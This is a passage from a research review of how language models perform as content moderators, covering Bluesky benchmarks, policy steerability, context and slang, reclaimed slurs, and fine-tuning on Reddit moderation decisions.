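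| System | Unsafe posts caught, of 24 | Harmless posts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 | 13 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 16 | 22 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 | 15 | 19 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 14 | 31 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 3 | 0 | 0.22 |

These scores have wide margins of error because there are so few unsafe posts. Gemini still scores much higher than Bluesky, entirely because of its higher recall. Bluesky labelled only three of these posts, all correctly, while nearly half of Gemini's flags were wrong, so a platform that removes flagged posts automatically might prefer Bluesky's result.

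The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Bluesky. Its moderators may have left a post alone because they never saw it, or because their unpublished rules have a higher threshold for "rude" than the public definition. The models processed every post, and their instructions were close to the annotators' standard.

Gemini's precision of 0.55 is much higher than the very low precision that Tonneau and colleagues found for GPT-5.1 on Twitter, partly because rule-breaking posts were more common in Gemini's test. If only 0.29% of posts broke the rules, as with hate speech on Twitter, and Gemini's error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 0.13.

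The scores on the other subsets are weaker evidence than they appear. All four models reached 0.92 on the moderated posts, but 83.7% of those posts were unsafe, so a program that flagged every post would score 0.91. Gemini scored 0.83 on the near-moderated posts, while Bluesky scored zero because the researchers chose posts it had not labelled. That subset does show that the models can find violations the platform missed. None of the four models flagged any of the safe posts, but these were press releases and news items, which are much easier to clear than ordinary people's jokes and arguments.

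Checking all 4,000 posts against the full policy cost about $41 with Gemini and $63 with GPT-5.6, or between one and two cents a post. At Gemini's rate, checking the 1.14 billion posts that the researchers collected over ten months would cost roughly $12 million. Gemma 4, which a platform can run on its own machines, processed about 49 posts per minute, including text and images, on a single high-end chip. Longer policies could cost more and work less well. Bluesky's policy was about 3,000 words in this test, while Meta's is over 26,000, and Palla and colleagues cite research showing that models can lose accuracy on long inputs well before the inputs reach the maximum length.

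### Rules or past decisions?

Platforms could also show the model their past decisions. Majumdar and colleagues tested this by giving models the label definitions, ten posts that Bluesky had given each label, and ten safe posts. They chose the labelled posts at random, by how typical they were of their label, or by how similar they were to the post under review.

Typical examples worked best. With them, Gemini's F1 on random posts was 0.59, compared with 0.60 for the full policy, a difference of one extra wrong flag in the counts above. Gemma 4 caught 22 of the 24 unsafe posts, up from 16 with the written policy, but it wrongly flagged 48 harmless posts, up from 22. Most of the other open models did worse with examples than with the written policy.

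Examples were also far more expensive, because the model has to process all their text and images each time. The cost of running the whole benchmark rose from $41 to $113 with Gemini and from $63 to about $2,000 with GPT-5.6. Gemma 4 took more than six times as long per post.

When the written policy and the examples led to different decisions, the annotators usually agreed with the decision based on the policy. Gemma 4 judged 27 of the moderated posts safe when given the policy but unsafe when given examples. The annotators had judged 22 of them safe, including one that read "Performative horseshit". The examples may be partly responsible, because they were Bluesky's past decisions, and the annotators disagreed with about one in six of the Bluesky labels they reviewed.

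Surprisingly, examples chosen for their similarity to the post did worst. Ten models wrongly flagged an average of 13.6% of harmless random posts when given typical examples, 17.2% with random ones and 28.7% with similar ones. Wrong flags for rudeness rose from 523 with typical examples to 1,247 with similar ones. The researchers suggest that similar examples encourage models to match superficial features of the wording or image.

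The way they selected the examples probably made this worse. Suppose a harmless post complains about the weather with a lot of swearing. The search finds the ten most similar posts that Bluesky labelled "rude", which probably contain the same swear words. It also finds the ten most similar safe posts, but these come only from organisations such as universities and news outlets, which seldom swear. The prompt therefore probably contains no examples of harmless swearing, which would make the model more likely to flag the complaint.

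*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two systems, Jev and Laya, which read ordinary text as a language model does but return only a choice, a probability or a score. Unlike in the Bluesky study, each post came with the five most similar past cases, whatever the decision had been, so a harmless post could come with harmless precedents. Across five benchmarks, including a text-only version of ModerationBench, precedents generally improved Jev's decisions. With Laya, they often changed how many posts it flagged without making it better at telling violations from harmless posts. Similar precedents clearly don't always hurt, but the systems differ too much from those in the Bluesky study to prove that how the examples were chosen explains the different results.

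Neither result shows whether a platform should use rules and precedents together on Bluesky posts. To save space, Majumdar and colleagues left the reasons and details out of the prompts that contained examples. A few well-chosen harmless examples beside a detailed rule might work better than either alone, and would take up much less space than a hundred posts with images.

### Why did specialised safety models do worse?

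Some companies train models specifically to detect harmful text and images. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, checks what users ask a chatbot and what the chatbot answers against a fixed list of harms. On ModerationBench, it moderated posts much worse than Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model it is based on, even when the researchers replaced its list of harms with Bluesky's policy.

They also compared Shieldstral, a policy-adaptive model from Mistral, with a general-purpose Mistral model. The counts for random posts again come from the paper's percentages.

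| Model | Policy | Unsafe posts caught, of 24 | Harmless posts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own | 10 | 104 | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 12 | 62 | 0.24 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Bluesky's | 20 | 46 | 0.44 |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 23 | 315 | 0.13 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Bluesky's | 21 | 75 | 0.35 |

Llama Guard's low score with its own list is unsurprising, since that list doesn't match Bluesky's, which restricts rudeness and non-sexual nudity, for example. Putting Bluesky's definitions in the prompt closed only about a third of the gap in F1, and Llama Guard still often classified targeted insults, graphic images and nudity as safe. The researchers conclude that training on a fixed list limits how far a prompt can change the model's decisions. The comparison is slightly uneven because Llama Guard received the labels and details but not the community guidelines.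 This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the guidelines added little for other models. Testing whether models in general follow a policy that contradicts their training would require changing the policy while keeping the posts the same.

Shieldstral has the opposite problem. It caught nearly every unsafe post but flagged about a third of all random posts. It had to answer ten separate questions about each post, one for each label, and the post counted as unsafe if any score passed 0.5, so each extra question added a chance of a wrong flag. A higher threshold might have improved its precision considerably. Shieldstral also has only 3 billion parameters, compared with the general model's 24 billion, so the result is weak evidence about policy-adaptive training itself.

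### Do models that disagree read the policy differently?

Putting the policy in the prompt also makes it possible to ask a model which rules support its decision. After each decision on the moderated posts, Majumdar and colleagues asked the model for a short explanation and exact quotations from the policy, which they had divided into 177 rules.

Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% of the rules, Qwen3.5 never cited 47.5%, and 40.1% were cited by neither model. Many of the rules concern matters such as copyright, financial scams and evading bans, which seldom arise in posts chosen for nudity, violence and rudeness, so the models did not necessarily overlook the rules they never cited.

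When the two models gave a post the same label, they also cited rules with similar frequency. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, was 0.82, compared with 0.58 when they gave different labels. The researchers see this as evidence that the models interpret the policy differently, but it is weak evidence because the models chose their quotations after deciding. If one model labels an image "porn" and the other labels it "sexual", each will naturally quote the definition of the label it chose, so their citations would differ whatever had caused the disagreement.

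The two models disagreed on individual posts, but neither was consistently stricter. Gemma 4 labelled "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie" a threat, citing the rule against promoting violence, while Qwen3.5 called it safe, citing an exception for "vigorous debate". When a post said of a government, "Kill it with fire!", Qwen3.5 labelled it a threat and Gemma 4 called it safe, citing the same exception. The prompt lists that exception under the rule on intolerance, and its exceptions for threats don't mention debate, so both models may have applied it to a post it wasn't meant to cover.

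Two authors then reviewed the cases in which Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 disagreed. For each case, they separately chose which model had made the better decision, or answered "both" or "neither". Their agreement (kappa) was only 0.27 on this question and 0.25 on which model had found better support in the policy for its decision. Agreement depended on the type of case. When the models disagreed about whether a post was rude or safe, the reviewers preferred the same decision only 40% of the time.

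This is relevant to Huang's proposal to sort easy cases from hard ones. Data from Reddit suggested that disagreement between a model and a moderator is a poor sign of a hard case. Disagreement between two models with the same policy may be a better one, since people who knew the policy well also disagreed about these posts. The study can't confirm this because the reviewers didn't answer the same question about posts on which the models agreed. Choosing among four options also tends to produce less agreement than judging a post safe or unsafe.

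### Finding the instructions that mislead

The Bluesky study added whole sections of policy at a time, so it can't show which sentences helped. In *Do Your Guardrails Even Guard?*, Das Antar, Huan and Banovic (2025) propose a way to estimate the value of each instruction. This is hard because an instruction that helps alone may be useless or harmful next to another, and seven instructions have 128 possible combinations. The researchers tested their method on judging résumés and predicting whether defendants would reoffend, not on social media posts, but a moderation prompt raises the same problem.

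The method gives each instruction i a probability θᵢ of being included in the prompt. At the start, θᵢ is centred on 0.5, so neither including nor omitting the instruction is strongly favoured. A sampling algorithm then tries thousands of sets of probabilities. For each set, it includes or omits each instruction at random according to θᵢ, collects the model's answers, and compares them with the experts' labels using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D = Σ p(y) log[p(y) ÷ q(y)], where p(y) is the share of cases to which experts gave answer y and q(y) is the share to which the model did. D is zero when the shares are identical, and the algorithm favours probabilities that make D small. An instruction probably helps if its θᵢ ends up well above 0.5, and probably does harm or adds nothing if θᵢ ends up well below.

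To check that this works, the researchers compared a correct instruction, taken from data on real résumés, with a deliberately wrong one, which said that better applicants have less work experience and more gaps in employment. As expected, θ averaged higher for the correct instruction (0.64) than for the wrong one (0.36), but the estimates are very uncertain. The 94% interval ran from 0.25 to 1 for the correct instruction and from almost 0 to 0.76 for the wrong one.

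The experiment also showed that an instruction's value depends on the rest of the prompt. Two instructions based on experts' views of good résumés averaged 0.54 and 0.58 when tested together. Their averages fell to 0.38 and 0.36 when the researchers added the data-based instruction, probably because the three overlapped heavily. A platform that tests its policy clauses one at a time could therefore keep several redundant ones.

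Selecting instructions in this way raised GPT-4o's F1 from 0.65 to 0.71 on résumés and from 0.62 to 0.66 on reoffending. These scores came from choosing instructions at random for each case, using the estimated probabilities. The best fixed combinations scored 0.68 and 0.63. It is unclear why random choice would beat them, since it ignores the case's content and its results should on average fall between those of the best and worst combinations. In moderation, two users who posted the same words could also be judged under different rules.

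A more basic weakness is that the method compares totals, not individual decisions. Suppose experts judge 27 of 1,000 posts unsafe. An instruction that leads the model to flag 27 posts would get a perfect score, even if all 27 were harmless. The F1 scores show that this did not happen with the résumés, but violations on a platform are much rarer, and a model can get their number right while flagging the wrong posts.

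The method also treats matching the reference labels as the goal, which can conflict with stated values. In the reoffending test, instructions to ignore a defendant's name, gender and ethnicity slightly reduced the match with recorded outcomes, so the method rejected them. A court might have good reasons to keep those instructions anyway. A platform might also tell its model not to judge a post by its dialect. If the platform's past moderators had removed too many posts in that dialect, their labels would make the instruction appear to reduce accuracy.

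A platform can check a single clause with a simpler test. To find out whether the exemption for quoted threats works, it could run the same set of quoted and genuine threats with and without the exemption in the prompt and compare the decisions. Adding the exemption should stop the model from removing posts that report threats, but not posts that make them.

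## Does the model use the policy and context it is given, or its own habits?

Comparing a model's decisions with and without one exemption shows whether the exemption has any effect. A platform also needs to know whether the model follows the policy at all or judges posts by the notion of harmful content it acquired in training. Both can lead to the same decisions, but the decisions differ when the platform adopts an unusual rule or when judging a post depends on a fact the model never learned.

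### Reading the post, then applying the policy

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) divides a decision into two steps. The model first works out what a text means, which here means the category of harm it concerns, if any, and how severe that harm is. It then applies the policy to that reading. The decision on text x under policy s is f(x, s) = g(h(x), s), where h produces the reading and g applies the policy.

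At either step, a model could wrongly remove the post in which the woman quoted a threat in order to report it. It might misread the threat as her own, or it might recognize the post as a report and remove it anyway because it treats all threatening words as violations, even those the policy exempts. An earlier post in which she asks for advice about a stalker could correct the first mistake but would not correct the second.

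Context should therefore affect the first step and policy the second, and the researchers define a measure for each. Context-sensitivity is the share of decisions that change when the model receives new facts under the same policy. Steerability is the share that change when the model receives a different policy for the same text.

Context-sensitivity = (1 ÷ N) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ + cᵢ, s) ≠ f(xᵢ, s)]

Steerability = (1 ÷ N) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ, s′) ≠ f(xᵢ, s)]

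Here N is the number of texts, cᵢ is the context added to text xᵢ, and s and s′ are the old and new policies. The term 1[…] equals 1 when the two decisions differ and 0 when they match, so both measures are flip rates. The researchers use the two steps to organise the experiments. They inferred the steps from the models' answers and did not look for them inside the models.

They tested 13 models, from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 down to the small Tiny Aya, including three trained specifically to detect harmful content. The texts were requests to chatbots, sometimes with the chatbot's answer, not social media posts. Judging them is a different task from moderating posts, because a post about a weapon may be news even when a request for help building it may be unsafe to answer. The results are therefore better evidence of how models treat policies and context in general than of how often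 they would err on a platform.

### Explaining new slang

The NovelPrompts dataset contains 194 English requests that people wrote using slang or events from after July 2024, close to when many of the models' training data ends. The writers tried to make each request impossible to judge without knowing the new term. Adding a short explanation of the term raised F1 by 0.06 on average, or about 10%. OpenAI's gpt-oss gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. With the explanations, Llama 3.1 70B and Cohere's Command A did about as well as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that a platform could run a cheaper model if it kept a glossary up to date.

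A second dataset, MultilingualPrompts, has 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, about half of which require local knowledge. Explanations did not consistently help on this dataset, probably because the models could already interpret most of the terms. One explanation was for "les meufs", everyday French slang that will have appeared many times in a large model's training data.

The models seem to use an explanation mainly when they have little knowledge of their own. They changed their decisions about twice as often on NovelPrompts as on MultilingualPrompts, and in both datasets more often on texts with rarer words. Word frequency only roughly indicates a model's knowledge, because a common word can acquire a new meaning. The models changed 38% of their decisions on a request that used "LeBron", a basketball player's name, as a sexual euphemism. They changed none on a request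 asking why people online kept saying "learn Chinese", a taunt telling bad basketball players that they will end up playing in China. But that request looks harmless under either meaning, so the models may have had no reason to change their decisions.

As a control, the researchers gave the models explanations that belonged to other requests. Average F1 barely changed, so the gain on NovelPrompts came from the explanations' content, not the extra text. Individual decisions still changed, and the models that changed most with relevant explanations also changed most with irrelevant ones. NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard had the highest flip rate in all of these experiments. A high context-sensitivity score can therefore partly reflect an unstable model.

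### Changing the policy

The steerability test used two variants of the standard policy, which covers misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual abuse, and violence and hate. The standard policy allows neutral information on most of these topics. One variant classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other classed any mention of any of the topics as unsafe, including a question such as "Where can I find resources on self-harm?"

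On MultilingualPrompts, the new policies should have changed over 15% of decisions. The models changed about 5%. The researchers ran three controls to find out why:

- With no policy in the prompt, accuracy stayed within about 0.02 of what it had been with the standard policy. High accuracy under an ordinary policy is therefore no evidence that the model is using it.
- With a policy that banned only mentions of ball sports, most models classified over 95% of a set of sports texts correctly. This rules out a general inability to apply an unfamiliar definition, although spotting a ball sport is much easier than telling neutral information from promotion.
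- When the prompt replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2" and left out any mention of safety, the models changed more than twice as many decisions in response to the new policies. This makes it unlikely that they simply could not understand the texts or the rules.

The researchers conclude that safety training leaves models with a boundary between safe and unsafe that is hard to move with a prompt. The table gives the average results for requests in MultilingualPrompts. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of safe texts and the percentage of unsafe texts that a model classifies correctly, so guessing scores 50%.

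| Policy in the prompt | Balanced accuracy, "safe" or "unsafe" | Balanced accuracy, "class 1" or "class 2" |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Self-harm allowed, all sexual content banned | 57.5% | 68.1% |
| Every mention of a listed topic banned | 54.1% | 55.9% |

Neutral names removed the whole loss under the first variant but almost none of it under the second. When the models judged chatbots' answers along with the requests, neutral names lowered accuracy under the second variant from 68.4% to 49.4%, so the extra changes were evidently often wrong.

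The comparison changed the instructions as well as the names. In the safety version, the model had to rate severity as low or high and then convert that rating into a decision. The neutral version stated directly which content on each topic belonged in which class. These simpler instructions may explain some of the improvement under the first variant. The equal scores under the standard policy don't rule this out, because a model can do well there without using the instructions.

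Another result complicates the explanation that models follow fixed habits. The researchers also applied the ball-sports policy to MultilingualPrompts, where it makes every request count as safe, even the harmful ones. Most models followed the policy. The exceptions were mainly the Claude models, Tiny Aya and Nemotron, which wrongly flagged at least 15% of the texts. So most models can set aside their usual standard when a policy is completely different from it. They have more trouble when a policy looks familiar but differs in a few clauses, as most platforms' policies would. Pointing out the unusual clauses in the prompt might help, but this needs testing.

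GPT-5.2 was among the most steerable models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Models that responded to one variant tended to respond to the other, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.65. But steerability was not reliably related to context-sensitivity or to accuracy under the standard policy, so a platform can't infer it from an ordinary benchmark. A platform shouldn't assume that a model built for moderation is steerable either, because Llama Guard also did poorly with Bluesky's policy.

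### Why flip rates are not enough

A flip rate counts all changed decisions, whether or not the changes were correct. Suppose a platform changes its policy and the correct decision changes for 150 of 1,000 posts. A model whose original decisions were all correct now changes 50 of them, including 40 that needed to change. Its flip rate is 50 ÷ 1,000, or 5%, while its rate of correct response is 40 ÷ 150, or 27%. It also made 10 needless changes among the 850 posts whose decisions should have stayed the same, or 1.2%.

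The table compares it with two other imaginary models.

| Model | Decisions changed | Of these, correct | Flip rate | Correct response | Needless changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the model above | 50 | 40 | 5% | 27% | 1.2% |
| B, which changes decisions at random | 50 | 8 | 5% | 5% | 4.9% |
| C, which changes many decisions | 150 | 75 | 15% | 50% | 8.8% |

Models A and B have the same flip rate, but only A is responding to the policy. Model C changes exactly the required 15% of decisions, so its flip rate looks perfect, but half of those changes are wrong.

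This makes the result of the MultilingualPrompts experiment look worse for the models. If all the changes were correct, a flip rate of 5% would mean the models made at most a third of the changes they should have. Any needless changes would lower that share.

However, the example ignores that the models' original decisions were far from perfect. A model that had already flagged the question about self-harm resources was wrong under the standard policy but would be right under the stricter one with the same decision. To allow for this, a tester can compare each original decision with the correct label under the new policy, and count a change as required only where the two differ. Alloula and colleagues report accuracy alongside flip rates for a similar reason, and the drop in accuracy under both variants supports their conclusion independently of the flip rates.

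### Reclaimed slurs

Policy and context can be hard to separate when a rule depends on who is speaking. Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur that targets them, which means they use it with pride or affection. A platform can exempt this use, but applying the exemption requires knowing something about the speaker that the post may not reveal.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested how models handle such posts. It used 300 examples, mostly from Twitter and an existing hate-speech dataset, with 100 each for the n-word, the b-word and the f-word (the slur against gay men). At least five members of the community targeted by the slur judged each post. They were asked to assume that the post's author belonged to that community, and they considered about 59% of the uses reclaimed.

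The audit compared four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) with four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). It also included Perspective, an older toxicity scorer that Google is shutting down. All of them agreed poorly with the community's majority judgement, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30 across the three slurs combined. On the n-word, nearly every system agreed with the annotators less than would be expected by chance. WildGuard, which was built to check requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

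Chance and Chang gave only ShieldGemma an explicit instruction that reclaimed use of slurs is allowed. ShieldGemma takes a policy and a text and outputs the probability that the text violates the policy. They counted any probability above 0.5 as a judgement that the slur was derogatory. When they added the exemption for reclaimed use to the hate-speech policy, ShieldGemma's F1 for identifying such use rose from 0.45 to 0.64.

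The probabilities fell for both kinds of post, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so this result doesn't by itself show that the policy worked as intended. On the n-word, where F1 rose most (by 0.29), they fell by 0.15 and 0.13, so the model hardly distinguished the two. ShieldGemma had been flagging too many posts, and most posts in the sample were reclaimed uses, so flagging fewer posts of both kinds improved the score. A program that called every post reclaimed would have had an F1 of about 0.74.

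A careful person who learned that reclaimed use is allowed, but knew nothing about who wrote the posts, might also become more hesitant about every post, so the drop doesn't prove that ShieldGemma ignored the exemption. But a platform that added the exemption would protect some reclaimed speech and miss more real abuse.

The other steerable systems received a longer prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory use. F1 rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 and fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. Chance and Chang also measured the share of changed labels that matched the annotators' judgement, which avoids the main weakness of a flip rate. For all three slurs, most of Gemma 2's changes were correct, while Llama 3 and WildChat generally made more wrong changes than right ones. Chance and Chang did not try to steer Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard, whose outputs they treated as fixed.

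The longer prompt also included an instruction to assume that the speaker belonged to the community, as the annotators had done. The shorter prompt did not, so the models given it were answering a different question from the annotators, which may explain some of their poor agreement. The gains from the longer prompt could come from the definitions, the assumption about the speaker, or both. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions in a prompt can't supply the contextual judgement these cases need. A fairer test of that claim would keep the definitions fixed and vary only what the model is told about the speaker.

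The definitions also changed the reasons models gave. Chance and Chang compared the rationales using TF-IDF, a score that is high for words that are frequent in one set of texts and rare in others. With the shorter prompt, models mentioned features such as emojis, hashtags and power dynamics, and their vocabulary varied by slur. For reclaimed uses of the b-word, they wrote "affectionately" and "playful". With the longer prompt, the rationales for all three slurs converged on words from the definitions, such as "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride". The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most characteristic term in rationales that called the n-word derogatory.

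Chance and Chang call these rationales more superficial. They suggest that when a prompt supplies the criteria, a model can write a fluent justification by stating that the post meets them or doesn't, but without criteria it has to point to something in the post. A user who reads "this expresses a low opinion of the group" learns little beyond the rule itself, whereas she can dispute a remark about the laughing emojis. Chance and Chang acknowledge that word counts can't measure the depth of reasoning, and that the earlier rationales may have differed partly because the models had no shared vocabulary to copy. The method also misses negation. "Positive" ranked highly in rationales for derogatory uses because models often noted the absence of positive intent.

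### Showing the model the conversation

The missing fact is often in the thread, as it might be for the woman reporting a threat. Early attempts to use threads had discouraging results. In *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020), two groups of people judged the same 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. Their verdicts differed on 13 comments (5.2%). Nine were judged toxic only with context, and four only without it. For example, "Great argument!" is praise on its own but probably sarcasm after "you're inherently stupid".

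The researchers then trained several classifiers on a larger set of 20,000 comments and found no evidence that the previous comment helped. A benefit would have been hard to detect, because annotators had judged only 210 of the 20,000 toxic, which left the classifiers little to learn from. Also, if the thread matters for about 5% of comments and a classifier already gets half of those right without it, using the thread perfectly would raise accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) tested Perspective with and without the previous post and concluded that the benefit might be visible only on posts whose meaning depends on context.

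Later results vary with the kind of context and the system. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reviews earlier work in which generic context often had no effect or made classifiers worse. In the same body of work, well-chosen context, such as article titles or earlier replies, raised F1 by 2 to 6 points. *Context Matters* (2025) found that information from the surrounding conversation greatly improved detection of abusive posts.

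*Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen, 2026) found almost no gain from showing models the comment that a reply responds to. The models were fine-tuned on 7,388 pairs of comments and replies in English and Danish. The best model's average F1 was 82% with the earlier comment and 81.6% without it. That average includes a label for whether the reply agrees with the earlier comment, which ought to be hard to judge without seeing that comment. Either most replies make their stance clear by themselves, or the model made little use of the earlier comment.

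Describing the setting can help more than that. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) tested language models on 4,500 Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian comments from YouTube and TikTok. Adding two sentences about the video to the prompt raised recall by 0.12 on average and F1 by up to 0.10. People wrote the descriptions by hand, and the descriptions sometimes left out what the comments were about.

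The largest test on current models shows that a model can use the thread and still move away from human judgement. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared Claude Haiku 5.5 with crowd workers on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Haiku had a strong habit of treating the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word and 51% of those with four or more. A single crowd worker flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

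Haiku reported that toxicity rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of depth in a thread, whereas the crowd's judgments show it falling slightly. Haiku tends to judge comments that address someone as more toxic, and deeper replies do this more often. When Haiku also saw the previous comment, which can show that a reply is simply answering someone, the gap between its trend and the crowd's grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level among replies. Claude Sonnet 5.5's gap stayed at about 1.4.

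These crowd workers had judged each comment alone, but a smaller set of 9,903 replies has labels from people who saw the previous comment. People who judged these replies alone were 2.48 times as likely to call a reply toxic when it answered a toxic comment as when it answered a non-toxic one. Seeing the previous comment raised that ratio to 3.36 for people but lowered it from 1.46 to 1.24 for Haiku, apparently because Haiku rated a toxic reply as milder when it followed another toxic comment. The 3.36 figure is uncertain because the people who saw the previous comment called only about 120 replies (1.2%) toxic.

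Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic didn't correct the habit either. It increased the false rise with depth by 0.26 points per level, and letting Haiku reason at length before answering increased it by 0.83. Giving it eight labelled examples also made the false rise worse, even though its overall agreement with the crowd improved slightly, from a kappa of 0.25 to 0.27. A platform that chose its prompt by average agreement would therefore have chosen one that treated replies less fairly. The woman's post about the threat also contains "you", so this habit could count against her regardless of what the policy exempts.

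Testing whether a model uses conversation context requires posts labelled by people who have read the thread. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) provides almost 3,000 such Reddit comments in six languages, labelled by native speakers. The annotators sometimes disagreed even after reading the thread, and the researchers found that many of these disagreements reflected different but defensible readings of the comment.

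### Can a model be too easy to persuade?

Alloula and colleagues warn that models which respond more to what they are told are also more easily swayed by false or irrelevant information, so responsiveness alone may not be a good reason for a platform to choose a model. Suppose a harasser writes "I know where you live" to someone and adds, "quoting a threat I got yesterday". A model that accepts the claim will apply the exemption and leave the threat up. A model that responds less to context might remove it, but would probably also remove a real victim's post quoting the same threat.

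Some evidence supports the warning. The models that changed most decisions after relevant explanations also changed most after irrelevant ones, and ShieldGemma became more lenient towards derogatory slurs when told to allow reclaimed ones. Irrelevant explanations did little harm to average F1, but Alloula and colleagues did not test deliberately false explanations. Their results may therefore understate the danger, because a false explanation that fits the post is much harder to recognise and disregard than an irrelevant one.

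The objection is also weaker for policy than for context. The platform writes the policy, so a model that follows it closely does what the platform wants, as long as users can't pass off their own text as part of the policy. In these experiments, the models that followed new policies were not reliably the ones that responded most to new facts, so a platform can look for a model that follows its rules closely but is more sceptical about claims in posts.

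How much a model should trust context depends largely on its source. The platform can take the thread and the time of posting from its own records, which a user cannot easily falsify. It usually can't verify whether someone belongs to a community that has reclaimed a slur, or whether they received the threat they quote. A slang glossary falls in between, because moderators can check the entries, but people who want to evade moderation could try to submit misleading ones.

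A platform could test for both problems by showing the model the same posts with no context, true context, irrelevant context, and plausible but false context. For the woman's post, the true context might be an earlier message in which she asks for advice about the sender. For the harasser's post, the false context would be his claim that he is quoting someone. A good model would change its decision when the true context requires it, and keep its decision when the false context comes only from the person who benefits from it.

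## Can fine-tuning teach a model to follow a policy?

Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, which may be why some habits persist despite instructions, such as Haiku's tendency to treat "you" as a sign of toxicity. Fine-tuning does change them, and researchers have used it to train models to reproduce one community's past decisions, apply any policy they are given, or reason from a policy to a decision. In each case the model may learn a different rule from the intended one, because training rewards any answer that matches the examples, and a cruder rule often produces most of those answers.

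| Goal of training | What a training example contains | What the model can learn instead |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a community's decisions | A comment, the comment before it, the community's rules, and whether moderators removed the comment | Features that often accompany removal, such as links or brevity |
| Apply any written policy | A policy, a post, and the label that the policy requires | A fixed notion of harm, or only how strict each policy is |
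| Reason from a policy | A policy and a post, with either a score for the model's answer or a chain of reasoning to imitate | To skip the reasoning, or to write reasons that fit the label |

### Copying a community's decisions

In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) tested whether small models can learn a community's standards from its moderators. From each of 15 popular subreddits, they took 5,000 comments that moderators had removed and 5,000 that moderators had left up in 2016 and early 2017. For each subreddit, they fine-tuned three models with under 15 billion parameters, giving them each comment along with the one before it and the subreddit's rules. They gave GPT-4o and two other large models the same information in a prompt, without fine-tuning them.

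The best small model, Mistral NeMo, agreed with the moderators on 78% of test comments and caught 78% of the removed ones. GPT-4o agreed on 66% and caught 45%. Adding two or four randomly chosen decisions to GPT-4o's prompt helped little or not at all.

Removals are much rarer in practice than in this test. If moderators removed 5% of comments and the models' error rates stayed the same, only about one in six of each model's flags would be correct. Mistral NeMo would catch far more violations than GPT-4o, but it would flag about a quarter of all comments.

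The researchers examined errors in r/changemyview, a debating forum where the small models agreed with moderators 91% of the time. The small models were more likely than GPT-4o to flag short, harmless comments, including "Very succinctly stated". Ten of 73 wrongly flagged comments contained links, and at least one large model judged each of those ten correctly. The researchers suspect that rules against promotion and unhelpful comments confused the small models. Links may also have been more common among removed comments, which would make them a useful clue in training even when they broke no rule.

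The fine-tuned models also worked to some extent in communities they had not been trained on. A model trained on r/aww, a forum for cute animals, agreed with the moderators of r/movies on 80% of comments. The best model trained on another community agreed with the moderators of r/askscience on only 65%. These are the best results from many models, and a new community could not know in advance which model to choose.

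Zhan and colleagues checked whether models transfer better between communities with similar rules. Across 15 subreddits and three models, only two tests found a significant link, about as many as chance would produce. They also gave each model its original community's rules instead of the new community's. The transfer therefore shows that communities remove some of the same things, but not that the models could follow unfamiliar rules.

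### Combining several communities

*MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by much the same team, combined fine-tuned models from seven subreddits to moderate 30 others. The name stands for "mixture of moderation experts". Given a comment and the one before it, a program estimates which of the seven communities the comment most resembles and gives each model a weight. The models then vote on whether to remove the comment, and the system counts the votes either equally or by weight.

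The best version reached an F1 of 0.72 on the 30 new subreddits, compared with 0.66 for a single model trained on all seven communities and 0.52 for GPT-4o. The results varied widely, from 0.52 in r/hillaryclinton to 0.81 in r/Overwatch. Another version used five models that each specialised in a type of violation, such as incivility or spam. Its best average was lower, at 0.67, but its scores varied much less between subreddits.

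These tests also used equal numbers of removed and non-removed comments. When the researchers lowered the share of removed comments to a more realistic 5%, the macro-F1 of the best version was 0.49 in r/Overwatch and 0.47 in r/hillaryclinton. A program that never removed anything would score 0.49. The system's cut-off for removal was much too low for ordinary traffic. However, the system ranked comments well in r/Overwatch, with an AUROC of 0.90, so moderators there could use it to decide what to review first.

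MoMoE also produces explanations. It records each model's vote and confidence, and GPT-4o turns the record into a short note that recommends removing, keeping or reviewing the comment. The note names the most heavily weighted model, gives the number of models that agreed, and quotes words that may have led to the decision. Goyal and colleagues checked 120 notes and found that all matched the record.

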